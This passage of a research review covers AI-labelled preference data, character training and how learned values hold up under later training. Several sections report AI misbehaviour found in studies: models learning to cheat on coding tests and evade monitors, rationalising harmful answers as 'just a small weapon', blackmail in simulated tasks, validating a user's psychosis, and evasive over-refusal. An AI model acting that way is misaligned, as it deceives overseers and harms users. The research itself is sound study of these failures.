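A developer could not have found the problem by reading the data. Only 4% of the full Olmo 3 preference dataset is multi-turn conversations. The user makes a factual correction in eleven examples, and the model never wrongly gives in. Removing up to 60,000 examples flagged by an attribution method had little effect. The tendency appears to come from slight differences between the writers across the whole dataset, which have no obvious connection with sycophancy.

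Pairs of responses from 23 models, judged by GPT-4.1, caused less than half as large an increase, probably because winners and losers from a varied pool rarely differ so much.

Style is vulnerable for the same reason. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, consider a feature that should not matter, such as bullet points, which the chosen writer uses in a fraction $p_c$ of its responses and the rejected writer in a fraction $p_r$. Someone who looks only at that feature can guess the label with accuracy

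$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_c - p_r|$$

With rates of 80% and 30%, that is 75%. The feature may be much more informative within one kind of prompt than across the dataset. In a mixed pool, the model that uses more bullet points sometimes writes the rejected response, so the feature is a less reliable clue.

Curci and colleagues replaced the responses in an existing multi-model dataset with responses from single pairs of models. All six students in the first comparison improved when trained on the original data. When the responses came from Qwen 3 models with 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, half of the students got worse and none improved as much as they had on the original data. The original data raised the 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model by 4.8 points on four benchmarks, while single pairs lowered it by 0.1 on average. Using responses from more models, without any judge, recovered part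 of the difference for most students.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Geng and colleagues, who matched the original data for two students using a single pair of writers. The studies used different students and writers, and neither study explains the disagreement. Using several writers seems safer, although the student will still learn any fault that is more common in good models than in bad ones.

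### Weak judges on unfamiliar pairs

Weak judges may also have to label responses unlike those they learned from. Jeon and colleagues tested this by training the weak model on helpfulness and then having it label harmlessness pairs. The DPO student recovered 22% of the gap, nearly the same as the 23% without the switch. However, the student had three times as many pairs to learn from after the switch, which may have offset any harm from it. In similar tests on images, the student sometimes did worse than its supervisor.

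Their remedy combines three weak judges. The student first learns from examples on which all three agree, and training then adjusts how much weight each judge gets. This raised the recovered share from 22% to 59%, compared with 41% when the judges had equal weights. The judges differed only in the random seed used to train them, so the method could correct for individual mistakes but probably not for a value that all three inherited from the same base model.

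The trained model may also have to judge pairs unlike those it was trained on. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others meant to measure the same thing. They used three datasets for helpfulness and three for harmlessness. The weak judges had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, and the students had 8 billion.

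Models that did well on pairs from their training dataset often did poorly on pairs from other datasets. A Llama student trained on the HelpSteer3 dataset ranked 75.7% of new HelpSteer3 pairs correctly, but only 54.4% of Anthropic's helpfulness pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Its weak judge scored slightly lower on both, at 74.0% and 53.0%.

The right comparison is between the student and its judge, and on that measure weak labels did rather well. With no special precautions, students beat their judges in 22 of 24 tests on unfamiliar datasets, but in only 9 of 12 on familiar ones.

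Most of the loss on unfamiliar data did not come from weak labels. On average, the students scored 6.4 points below a strong model trained on correct labels from the test dataset. Strong models trained on correct labels from the original dataset scored 5.2 points below it, so weak labels can explain only about 1.2 points of the loss. Datasets that share the name "harmlessness" evidently reward somewhat different things, and they also differ in superficial ways, such as how often the longer response wins.

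With ANCHOR, Le and colleagues' own method, weak labels lower the student's score by 0.2 points instead of 1.2. They theorize that training on one dataset distorts more general knowledge from pretraining, so ANCHOR adds a penalty when the student's internal activations move away from those of a frozen copy. With the penalty, the Llama student ranked 61.2% of Anthropic's helpfulness pairs correctly, up from 54.4%. In the same test, a Qwen student did worse with the penalty than without it.

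PGR is less informative than the difference in raw accuracy when the ceiling is barely above the judge. One student in the study beat its judge by 0.8 points and got a PGR of about 1,000%, because the ceiling was less than a tenth of a point above the judge.

### Confident mistakes

Accuracy does not show whether a student is confidently wrong in cases where its supervisor is too unsure to notice. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, studied this with what they call a bias-variance analysis. It starts from a limit on the student's error:

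$$\text{student's error} \;\le\; \Big(\sqrt{\text{supervisor's error}} + \sqrt{\text{disagreement}}\Big)^2$$

Each quantity is an average squared difference between scores. If the supervisor's error is 0.04 and the disagreement between student and supervisor is 0.01, the triangle inequality, applied to their square roots, puts the student's error between 0.01 and 0.09. The student could therefore be much better or much worse than its supervisor, depending on whether they disagree where the supervisor is wrong or where it is right.

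The disagreement then splits into parts:

$$\text{disagreement} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{Var}_{\text{student}} + \text{Var}_{\text{supervisor}} - 2\,\text{Cov}$$

The bias is the difference between the two models' average scores, the variances measure how spread out each model's scores are, and the covariance measures how much the two models' scores rise and fall together.

Osooli and colleagues compared these parts using a measure they call blind-spot deception, the share of the student's errors in which the student's confidence in the right answer is below 25% while the supervisor's is between 25% and 75%. Despite its name, it does not measure intent to deceive. They trained Llama models in four ways on each of two safety datasets, using SFT and reinforcement learning but not DPO.

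The measure ranged from 0.2% to 45.7%. It was highest where the student's confidence varied most, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the eight results. Part of this correlation follows from the definitions. The standard deviation of the student's confidence was about 0.12 in the setting with the lowest figure and about 0.30 in the setting with the highest. With a standard deviation of 0.12, confidence centred on 50% would rarely fall below 25%. A wide spread is a reason to look for confident mistakes, but eight results are too few to show that it predicts them in general.

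The student's training method made a visible difference. The figures were at most 4.0% for students trained with SFT and ranged from 1.9% to 45.7% for those trained by reinforcement learning from the weak model's preferences. The supervisor's training also mattered, but its effect on confident mistakes reversed between the two datasets.

### What the student must already know

If weak labels mainly draw out what a student already knows, they should fail on a student that knows too little. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using 471 snapshots of Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B saved at successive points in pretraining. They trained each snapshot as a reward model on preference labels from a 1-billion-parameter model of the same family, with one dataset for harmlessness and one for helpfulness.

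The earliest snapshots did worse than their supervisor. Later ones overtook it, after which more pretraining brought little improvement. The best predictor of success was how accurately a linear classifier could predict the preferences from a snapshot's activations before any training on weak labels. For Pythia on harmlessness, this accounted for about 90% of the variation. The close match is partly built into the experiment, because Yao and colleagues froze each snapshot and trained only a linear layer on top of it, so the student could learn only what its activations already encoded.

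The result fits Young's latent value hypothesis. Like Im and Li's experiments, it also suggests checking the student's activations before paying for a large set of weak labels.

Yao and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified model, training on weak labels moves the student closer to the correct rule, up to a point, if pretraining has already brought it close enough. The guarantee on its remaining error includes the term $2\phi^2/\mu^2$, where $\phi$ measures how much the supervisor's systematic errors bias the average update and $\mu$ measures how strongly training moves the student towards the right answer. More labels do not shrink this term. In their simulations, students that trained for too long drifted back towards the supervisor's level, which is a reason to stop early.

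### Using weak labels selectively

A student does not need weak labels for questions it can already answer correctly, so Lang and colleagues train it to predict which questions those are. If the predicted probability of a correct answer is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

They tested this on three question-answering datasets, with a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model supervising one with 14 billion. The table gives accuracy in percent.

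| Dataset | Supervisor | Student, all weak labels | Student, selective labels | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (SciQ) | 83.8 | 88.1 | 90.6 | 93.4 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 78.9 | 80.9 | 83.4 | 89.9 |
| Everyday situations (CosmosQA) | 79.1 | 81.4 | 83.9 | 89.7 |

The student improved by about 2.5 points on each dataset, and its ability to judge which questions it could answer carried over to types of question it had not been trained on.

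Lang and colleagues did not test the method on value preference pairs, where it would be harder to apply. Training the student to predict when it is right requires questions with known answers, and for values somebody has to decide what those answers are. As with Cho and colleagues' method, the student's mistakes could also be reinforced. If it labels flattery as kind with high confidence, it will keep that label even where a weak supervisor could have corrected it.

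## Which values do trained models end up with, and do they last?

Accurate labels are useful only if the trained model behaves as the constitution describes. The first test of this used human judges, but most later studies have used AI judges.

### The crowdworkers' verdict in 2022

Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers talk to two models at once and pick the better response at each turn. The workers made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, covering 24 versions of the models. The researchers converted these choices into Elo scores, the kind of rating used in chess. Elo is the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale, where a model with a 100-point lead wins 64% of comparisons.

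The model trained on AI labels for harmlessness was significantly more harmless than the one trained on human labels, and less harmful at any given level of helpfulness. It was almost never evasive and usually explained why it objected to a request.

The comparison gave the AI labels an advantage, though. When the researchers collected the human labels, they had asked workers to choose the less harmful response, and workers had often chosen stock refusals. For the new test, they told workers to prefer a thoughtful response to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The model trained on human labels was therefore judged by a different standard from the one it had learned. Its harmlessness score fell late in training, and Bai and colleagues suspect this was because it kept getting more evasive. The result shows that developers can move a model to a new standard by writing it down, without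 collecting new human harmlessness labels, but not that AI labels are better than human labels collected under the same instructions.

Another measure scored each model separately. Workers tried to provoke harmful responses from a single model and rated their success from 0 to 4, and the researchers trained a language model to predict those ratings. By this measure, the models trained with AI labels and the one trained with human labels all became less harmful during training, while a model trained only to be helpful became more harmful.

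Training for too long produced the harsh answers and stock reassurances mentioned earlier. When a user asked whether white people are superior to other races, one overtrained model's response rejected the idea in its first sentence. The rest included a reassurance that it was normal to wonder, the line "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are", and an offer to listen. Bai and colleagues regard this as an example of Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. A little warmth probably did help a refusal win the judge's comparisons, but a reward model trained on those comparisons has no built-in limit on how much warmth it rewards.

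### Which stage sets a model's opinions?

Bhatia and colleagues measured how much SFT and the subsequent preference optimisation each change the opinions a model expresses. They wrote 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and sampled five answers to each question at many points during training. GPT-4o classified every answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications and agreed with 92%.

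SFT had a large, early effect. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the average probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points. Most of that change came in the first 9% of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, made it 15 points more supportive instead. The datasets leaned the same way, with 72% of the relevant WildChat examples neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones supportive. Both datasets were meant mainly as examples of following instructions, and their creators probably gave little thought to immigration.

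Preference optimisation on UltraFeedback changed much less. DPO shifted no stance on abortion, immigration or climate change by more than 13 points. On climate change, the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO raised support by 20 points, and SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model, raised it by 27. Bhatia and colleagues describe the effect of all three algorithms as minimal, which understates the effects of PPO and SimPO.

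The researchers suspected the small changes came from the lack of contrast in these pairs, so they repeated the experiment with their synthetic pairs of supporting and opposing responses. When the chosen responses supported immigration, DPO raised the model's support by 53 points and SimPO by 15, while PPO left it unchanged. PPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model seems to have prevented a shift, since the model drifted further when the researchers weakened the penalty.

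So a large change in values requires preference pairs that clearly contrast values, but the size of the change also depends on the algorithm. Adding ordinary preference data after SFT is therefore unlikely to correct opinions that the SFT data introduced by accident. Pairs that directly contrast an accidental opinion with the one the developer's constitution calls for are more likely to correct it, at least partly.

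### Olmo 3 became less safe

General preference data can still change a model's values considerably. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels, 2026), a LessWrong forum analysis, tracked the values of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model through every stage of its training. It used 43,960 questions, each forcing a choice between two of 265 values. A language model scored how strongly each answer favoured either value, and the researchers ranked all the values by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to these scores.

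The ranking changed most during the second round of SFT and during DPO. After SFT, which included explicit safety data, values such as sensitivity to trauma and suitability for a user's age rose. After DPO they fell again, while values such as luxury and sexual freedom rose. In one example, the DPO model had learned to validate a user's psychosis.

This seems to conflict with the finding that preference optimisation barely changes a model's opinions. The two studies measured different things, but their results may also differ because of how Olmo 3's preference pairs were made. Blank and colleagues traced Olmo 3's sycophancy to slight, recurring differences between the two models that wrote many of those pairs.

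Two further experiments show that a dataset's effect is hard to predict from its labels. In the first, Sun, Conmy and Engels trained the SFT model on 16,000 of the original pairs and, separately, on the same pairs with every label reversed. The reversed labels made the model safer, and they changed its values more than the original labels did. The researchers conclude that it was easier to push the model further in the direction SFT had set than to undo that training.

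In the second, they trained the model on the harmlessness pairs from HH-RLHF. The model became less safe, even though the chosen responses in those pairs are safer than the rejected ones. They attribute this to the chosen responses still being far less safe than what Olmo would have written itself. That explanation is incomplete, because the DPO loss has no term for absolute safety. But if both responses in a pair help with a harmful request, the pair gives the model no example of refusing, and training can weaken its habit of doing so.

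The researchers also found a flaw in the original test. For some values, such as respect for intellectual property, the highest-scoring answers were consistently refusals, so a model that refuses more often will seem to give more weight to all of those values. Among the 12 leading models tested earlier, the rankings of Claude models correlated strongly with refusal, while those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 correlated strongly in the opposite direction. When the researchers built a second version of the test with no refusals in it, the safety-related values still tended to rise and fall together, but less so.

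### Training one value at a time

One possible way to avoid such surprises is to choose pairs that teach a single value. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) tried this with 15 values, including honesty, humour and, for comparison, deception. A Mistral model listed the values expressed in each response from four public datasets. The researchers kept pairs in which only one response expressed the target value, and labelled that response "chosen" regardless of its original label. They trained eight models on these pairs with DPO, had the models write about political topics, and counted how often the target value appeared. The table gives the average percentages for three versions of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model.

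| Version of OLMo 2 | No intervention | Instruction to express the value | DPO | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.9 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 18.7 |
| After SFT | 2.8 | 25.5 | 4.1 | 30.9 |
| After full post-training | 2.7 | 53.8 | 3.9 | 56.4 |

DPO alone had little effect on models that had already been through SFT. A one-line instruction had a much larger effect, and adding DPO to it added only 3 to 6 points in the post-trained models. This agrees with what Bhatia and colleagues found on public preference data. The labels were also unreliable for some values. Human annotators found the target value in 77% of the chosen responses on average, but in only 38% of those labelled as empathetic, perhaps because people expect some empathy from any chatbot and no longer notice it.

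The two studies disagree about the effect of $\beta$. In one, models trained for fairness and given an instruction expressed fairness in 82% of responses when $\beta$ was 0.01, compared with 39% when it was 0.9. DPO theory predicts that a smaller $\beta$ allows more change, but Bhatia and colleagues report that smaller values reduced the change in stance. The reason for the difference is unclear.

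Arora and colleagues found several side effects. Models trained for most of the positive values refused more harmful requests. Models trained for creativity refused fewer, and their refusals dropped more than those of models trained for violence or deception. For all 15 values, the models used more empathetic and validating language. However, these tests combined DPO with the instruction, which accounted for most of the change in the target value and so may have caused most of the side effects too.

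Liu and colleagues studied side effects more systematically, starting from 66 values in Anthropic's constitution. Many are specific, such as giving honest feedback on creative work under pressure to praise it, or not moralising when nobody has asked. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.6 model judged 334,610 existing preference pairs and found a clear difference on at least one of these values in 82% of them. How much value data a developer has depends on what counts as a value, and this list includes avoiding padding and unnecessary caveats, which others would call style. That may explain why this result seems inconsistent with the earlier finding that public pairs contain little contrast in values.

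To test the trained models, the researchers wrote 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. If $a$ is a model's average score for following a value before training, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $a'$ is its score afterwards, the effect of training is

$$G = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a' \ge a \\[2mm] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

A rise from 0.4 to 0.6 gives 0.33, meaning training closed a third of the remaining gap. A fall from 0.4 to 0.3 gives −0.25. The researchers calculated $G$ for each of the 49 values they could train with DPO, measured against all 66 values.

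Training on a value strengthened it, closing between 26% and 42% of the gap on average, depending on the model and on whether the researchers used DPO or SFT. But the side effects on other values were more than half as large. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model under DPO, the score on the trained value rose by an average of 0.17, while scores on other values moved up or down by an average of 0.10. In the worst case, training on one value removed 79% of the model's adherence to another.

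DPO produced nearly the same pattern of side effects in four models from two families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters (rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.93). A developer might therefore use a small model to predict which values will weaken in a larger one. Part of the agreement may be because some values rise or fall after any training of this kind. The patterns under DPO and SFT were less alike (correlations of 0.58 to 0.69), but the SFT runs used synthetic data and the DPO runs used existing pairs, so the difference may come from the data as much as from the method.

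### Training a whole character

Companies usually train a model to have a consistent character rather than a single value. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open recipe for this in *Open Character Training*. They wrote 11 constitutions of about ten first-person statements each. One describes a candid assistant that puts the good of humanity first, another a loving assistant, and a third a malicious assistant that hides bad advice behind a helpful manner. Most of the others concern tone, such as sarcastic or poetic.

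The training has two stages:

1. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers each prompt with the constitution in view, and its response is the chosen one. The student answers without the constitution, and its response is the rejected one. The student then trains on these pairs with DPO, plus a small SFT term on the chosen responses.
2. The resulting model writes 10,000 texts about itself, such as an encyclopedia entry on its beliefs, and holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. It then trains on all of this with SFT.

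The students were Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each pair compared a fresh answer from GLM, a stronger model, with the student's own. In the experiments described earlier, pairs like these taught students style instead of safety. That risk matters less for a sarcastic character, where style is the intended behaviour, than for the candid and loving characters, where the student learns GLM's habits along with the values.

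The researchers gave each model two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", told it to adopt one without revealing which, and had a judge guess the choice from the response. They used this test instead of asking the models to describe their own characters because such reports are often unreliable. They repeated it 25,000 times with about 150 traits and ranked the traits by Elo score. The three models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. The models also avoided opposing traits that the constitutions did not mention. For example, the candid and loving characters both avoided arrogance, but the candid one leaned more towards ethics and less towards sycophancy.

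Maiya and colleagues tested how robust the characters were by telling the models to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves. They then used a small classifier to predict the character from each response. Models that had only a system prompt often reverted to sounding like a generic assistant, whereas the trained models mostly stayed in character. In a harder test, the original model wrote the first answer in a conversation, and the trained model continued when the user asked for more. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which accounts for both false and missed identifications and is 1 when identification is perfect.

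| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| DPO, then SFT on the model's own texts | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The second stage clearly helped, but the researchers are unsure why. It also added 12,000 training examples, and they did not compare it with adding the same amount of data from another source.

A model that keeps a recognisable character has not necessarily kept its values. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the caring, casual and poetic versions of Llama all declined to help, differing only in manner. A classifier that recognises poetry would detect the poetic character even if the model's advice had changed.

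In a similar test on values, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen models on 64 sets of six values. They then inserted into the conversation an answer that violated those values and checked whether the model returned to them in its next turn. Models returned more reliably when their internal representations of the six values were similar (a correlation of 0.43). Similarity between the written descriptions of the values did not significantly predict this. A constitution can therefore read as coherent and still combine values that conflict within the model.

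Character training may also affect accuracy. Maiya and colleagues report no notable loss of ability except in the malicious character, whose constitution encourages misleading answers. However, Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions, fell from 54.7 to 47.4 with the loving constitution and to 47.9 with the candid one, which is meant to make the model tell hard truths. This may be peculiar to Qwen, since its score on a test of commonsense reasoning rose by about 10 points and the other two models showed no comparable drop on TruthfulQA.

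### When later training rewards the opposite

Developers usually follow preference training with more reinforcement learning, often on mathematics and code, which can leave a model's values largely intact. In Olmo 3, the final reinforcement learning stage rewarded only answers that a program could check, and Sun, Conmy and Engels found that the model's ranking of values hardly changed.

The harder case is training that rewards behavior the constitution forbids. This can happen by accident, when a model earns reward by exploiting a loophole in a coding task. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, suggest that such training may have contributed to recent incidents in which AI agents broke rules they knew, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face's servers.

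They gave gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, a constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never cheat on an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six particular cheeses. They included the last two because the original model lacked these preferences, which makes them easy to track. The model trained first on synthetic documents about the constitution, then on answers that followed it, and finally with reinforcement learning, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. The training did not include DPO, so the results apply only indirectly to preference pairs.

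In the first experiment, the researchers rewarded the model for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems and penalised it for answering the same requests in plain language. Without character training, the share of new rewritten requests to which gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% after 60 steps. The character-trained models had reached 60% by then, and had caught up after 120 steps. Continuing to reward them for following the constitution on other prompts slowed the change further, but the rate still reached 65%.

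The rule against harm does not seem to have caused the delay, because a model trained on the constitution without that rule was about as slow to change. Reminding the models of their constitution after the harmful training did not bring the rate back close to its original level.

In 92% of the cases where the character-trained models gave a harmful answer, they still considered their rules first, but argued in their written reasoning that the rules did not apply, for instance because a homemade knife is "just a small weapon". Without character training, gpt-oss-20b did so in 34% of such cases. A monitor could look for these excuses in the reasoning, which would make the harmful answers somewhat easier to detect than if the model complied without comment.

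In the second experiment, the models trained on coding tasks with loopholes. The researchers then gave them new tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. On one set of these tasks, gpt-oss-20b's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The character-trained models also learned to cheat, even when about a quarter of each training step rewarded them for following the constitution. The examples in that quarter were single questions and answers, which may have been too unlike the coding tasks to help. On another set of coding tasks, AI monitors caught a smaller share of the character-trained models' cheating.

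The constitution had more lasting effects on behaviour other than what the later training rewarded. On written tasks with an obvious loophole, such as a thank-you note graded by how often it contains words like "grateful", the character-trained models still cheated about half as often as gpt-oss-20b. After the training on harmful requests, they barely lied more than before, whereas gpt-oss-20b lied more. But not all such effects lasted. The preference for America often faded, even when the later training did not oppose it, while the preference for certain cheeses mostly survived.

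Khursheed and colleagues also tested whether the way the rules are taught matters. One version of the constitution gave the rules without reasons. Another said that the model must follow them because the constitution assigns them. A third derived the other four rules from the one about America, saying for example that the model should avoid harm because the country's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. The three versions made little difference to how quickly the models became harmful, how much they cheated or how they excused themselves. This is surprising because earlier work had found that explaining rules helps models apply them in new situations. But national advantage is an odd reason for avoiding harm, and an explanation based on the people who would suffer might hold up better. The researchers trained one fairly small model only once on each version, so they could have missed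 a modest difference.

The training in both experiments was also harsher than a model would usually undergo by accident. Half the prompts in the first experiment contained the mathematical disguise, and every coding task in the second had a loophole. Earlier studies of milder conditions had mixed results. In some, the effects of character training survived later reinforcement learning with little loss, but in another, a small share of conflicting examples erased them.

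### Behaviour, stated values and the choice of judge

A model's stated values can differ from its behavior. Khursheed and colleagues measured both, and found that character training had the intended effect on stated values. The trained models almost always picked the American company when asked to choose, and the version that had learned reasons cited American interests to explain its choice. But in simulated office tasks that allow harmful actions such as blackmail, two of the three trained versions took such actions somewhat more often than the original gpt-oss-20b.

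Most of the other tests fall between these extremes. They examine ordinary responses, which reveal more than a questionnaire, but they do not let the model act. Most also rely on an AI judge, and in several studies that judge had helped make the training data.

| Study | What the main test examines | Who scores it | Role of the scorer in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Responses in live conversations | Crowdworkers | None in the AI harmlessness labels |
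| Bhatia and colleagues | Opinions expressed in answers | GPT-4o | None in the synthetic pairs |
| Arora and colleagues | Values expressed in political writing | A Mistral model | Labelled the pairs |
| Liu and colleagues | Choices between conflicting values | Qwen 3.6 27B | Labelled the pairs |
| Maiya and colleagues | Traits shown in responses | GLM 4.5 Air | Wrote the chosen responses |
| Khursheed and colleagues | Harmful answers and cheating | Mostly Claude models | Wrote training data and gave rewards |

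If the Qwen model wrongly labels blunt responses as more honest, the student will learn to be blunt, and the same Qwen model will then rate the student as more honest. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may be circular in this way and recommend human raters and other judges. The problem is less serious for side effects, because a shared bias does not obviously explain why training on one value would weaken another.

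Some results take little judgment to score. A program that passes an impossible test must have cheated, and it is clear whether a model picked the American company. For the rest, Khursheed and colleagues had models other than Claude rescore their major results, and the main findings held.

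## Does AI-labelled value data stay adequate as models grow?

Most experiments so far used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, but developers apply the same methods to much larger ones. As models grow, AI-labelled value data stays adequate only if the labels are right for the responses the student model writes now, and someone can tell whether they are.

A label can meet one of these conditions and fail another. When a burglar asks for help, anyone can check a label marking refusal as the better response, but a student model that already refuses learns nothing from it. A capable student may instead need a label comparing two subtly different pieces of medical advice, which very few people could check.

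### An eight-billion-parameter test

Making models larger may help at first, since a very small model might be unable to improve itself. In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) repeated the Constitutional AI procedure with Llama 3-8B, which has less than a sixth as many parameters as the largest model Bai and colleagues used. Zhang trained the model on about 10,000 of its own revisions, then used DPO to train it on 5,000 pairs of its answers that GPT-4o had judged for harmlessness.

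The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%. The average score on MT-Bench, which rates answers in two-turn conversations out of 10, fell from 6.05 to 5.46. Zhang attributes the lower score to refusals of toxic questions, but MT-Bench consists of ordinary tasks such as writing and reasoning. Most of the loss also came in the second turn, where the score fell by one point, compared with 0.2 in the first.

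Another fault may explain more of it. The trained model sometimes failed to end its response and kept thanking the user and wishing them a great day with a smiley, in slightly different words each time. Zhang traced this to revisions that contained strings of repeated emojis, which the model had learned to imitate.

Zhang's experiment tested only one model size, so it cannot support the paper's conclusion that self-improvement is an emergent property, appearing only in sufficiently large models. The 52-billion-parameter model used for comparison had different pretraining and data, and was not trained on revisions full of emojis. Llama wrote the revisions but GPT-4o supplied the preference labels, so half of the procedure was not self-improvement.

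In *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, Zhang later tried cleaning the data. GPT-4o-mini removed emojis, repetition loops and broken endings from the revisions, with instructions not to make any response more or less willing to help. It then cleaned the student's paired answers the same way before GPT-4o judged them.

Zhang reports that training was stable and free of collapse. The implicit reward margin grew from 0.02 to 0.38, and by the end the student ranked 68% of the pairs correctly. These figures only measure how the student scores existing, cleaned text. A student could rank such text well and still get stuck repeating itself when writing its own. Zhang prepared tests of repetition, helpfulness and harmful answers but did not run them, and did not train a new model on uncleaned data for comparison.

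The emoji explanation is still more convincing than a size threshold, because it identifies a specific fault that a developer can remove. But even if the cleaning worked, the small model needed two stronger models, one to tidy its text and one to judge it, and a developer training the strongest model available has no stronger model for either task.

### Do larger judges give better labels?

Bai and colleagues tested models of several sizes as judges on 438 pairs of responses, using their own decisions about which response in each pair was better. They had written 221 of the pairs for earlier work, but models now judged well over 90% of those correctly, so they wrote 217 harder ones. The new pairs were mostly about subtle harms, and included cases where a harmless and helpful response should beat an evasive one.

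Accuracy rose with model size, and reasoning before answering helped the larger models considerably. The trend led the researchers to expect that models with more than 52 billion parameters would compete with preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. The result depends on people being able to write harder questions when the old ones become too easy, and to agree on the answers.

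*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) compared three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model as labellers. Each model chose between two summaries of a Reddit post, and its choices were compared with those of human annotators who had been confident in their answers. The researchers also swapped the order of the summaries to see how often a labeller chose the same position, first or second, both times.

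| Labeller | Agreement with human labels | Chose the same position in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L (largest) | 78.0% | 18% |
| PaLM 2 S | 73.8% | 21% |
| PaLM 2 XS (smallest) | 62.7% | 56% |

The smallest labeller followed position more often than content, so its labels contained less information even after Lee and colleagues averaged over both orders.

Using more computation did not improve the largest judge. When Lee and colleagues averaged sixteen lines of reasoning for each pair, agreement fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how much randomness they allowed. Bai and colleagues had found a small gain from averaging five.

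### Do better labels give a better student?

In the table, the labeller's agreement with human labels falls by 4 points and then by another 11 as the labeller shrinks. Lee and colleagues measured this only on summarisation. Young misreads these figures as consistent falls across tasks in the quality of the trained models, and cites them as evidence that larger labellers produce better-trained models.

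The effect on the trained model was much smaller. The researchers trained PaLM 2 XS once with labels from the largest model and once with labels from a model of its own size. Human raters preferred the first version's summaries to the SFT baseline's 71% of the time, and the second version's 68%. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Both versions wrote longer summaries than the baseline, and after a correction for length both figures were 59%.

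Random error may be one reason why a 15-point drop in label agreement harmed the student so little. If the human labels were all correct and the labellers' mistakes were all random, the flip rates would be 22% and 37%. By the $1/(1-2e)^2$ rule, teaching the same preference with the small labeller would then take about five times as many pairs. The dataset's 92,000 pairs may have been enough with either labeller.

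Another of Lee's experiments is hard to reconcile with this. Two prompts for the largest labeller gave 76.1% and 78.0% agreement with human labels. Raters preferred the student trained with the better prompt's labels in 59% of direct comparisons, or 55% after the length correction. This two-point difference in agreement seemed to matter more than the earlier fifteen-point difference. Yet the reward model for the better prompt was less accurate, at 74.2% compared with 77.9% for the worse one. Agreement with human labels is evidently a poor guide to how good the student will be.

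The harmlessness results are closer to value training, and AI labels did better than human labels there. The largest labeller agreed with human harmlessness labels only about 72% of the time, but raters judged 88% of responses harmless from the student trained on AI labels, compared with 76% for a student trained on human labels and 64% for the baseline. A student that refused everything would score 100%, so part of the advantage could come from extra caution. Lee and colleagues did not vary the labeller's size on this task.

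### How pairs go stale

So far, this section has treated the student model as fixed and varied the labeller. In practice the student changes too, sometimes within a single training run, and each label covers only the two responses the labeller compared.

Suppose a student gives harmful help in 40% of its answers to risky requests, and a developer samples two answers to each request. About 48% of the pairs will contain one harmful and one harmless answer. If training then cuts the rate of harmful help to 1%, only about 2% of new pairs will contain one of each. In almost all the others, both answers are harmless, so the judge has to choose between them on some other basis.

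The developer could keep using the old pairs, which still contrast a better response with a worse one, but DPO gives a pair little weight once the student firmly ranks its responses in the labelled order. The old pairs also contain nothing about habits the student has picked up since. If every pair compares a refusal with harmful help, no label covers the choice between a plain refusal and one that ends by telling the user they are valued, so the student can drift towards the second without contradicting any label.

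New pairs are more relevant but harder to label, because the two answers are closer in quality. The judge that added 0.8 for length picked the better but shorter response only 43% of the time when the quality gap was 0.5. It would pick that response 89% of the time if the gap were 2.94. A bias that is harmless early in training can therefore outweigh the difference in quality later.

Reward models become outdated in the same way. Bai and colleagues generated the response pairs for labelling with the same model they used to start reinforcement learning, so that the reward model would score responses similar to those it was trained on. They expected this similarity to last only through the early phases of reinforcement learning. Developers can train a new reward model periodically, but this is slow.

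Lee and colleagues tried a direct method that removes the reward model. During reinforcement learning, the judge scores each new response from 1 to 10, and the final score is the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. With the small judge on summaries, raters preferred the student trained this way to the one trained with a reward model 60% of the time, or 56% after the length correction.

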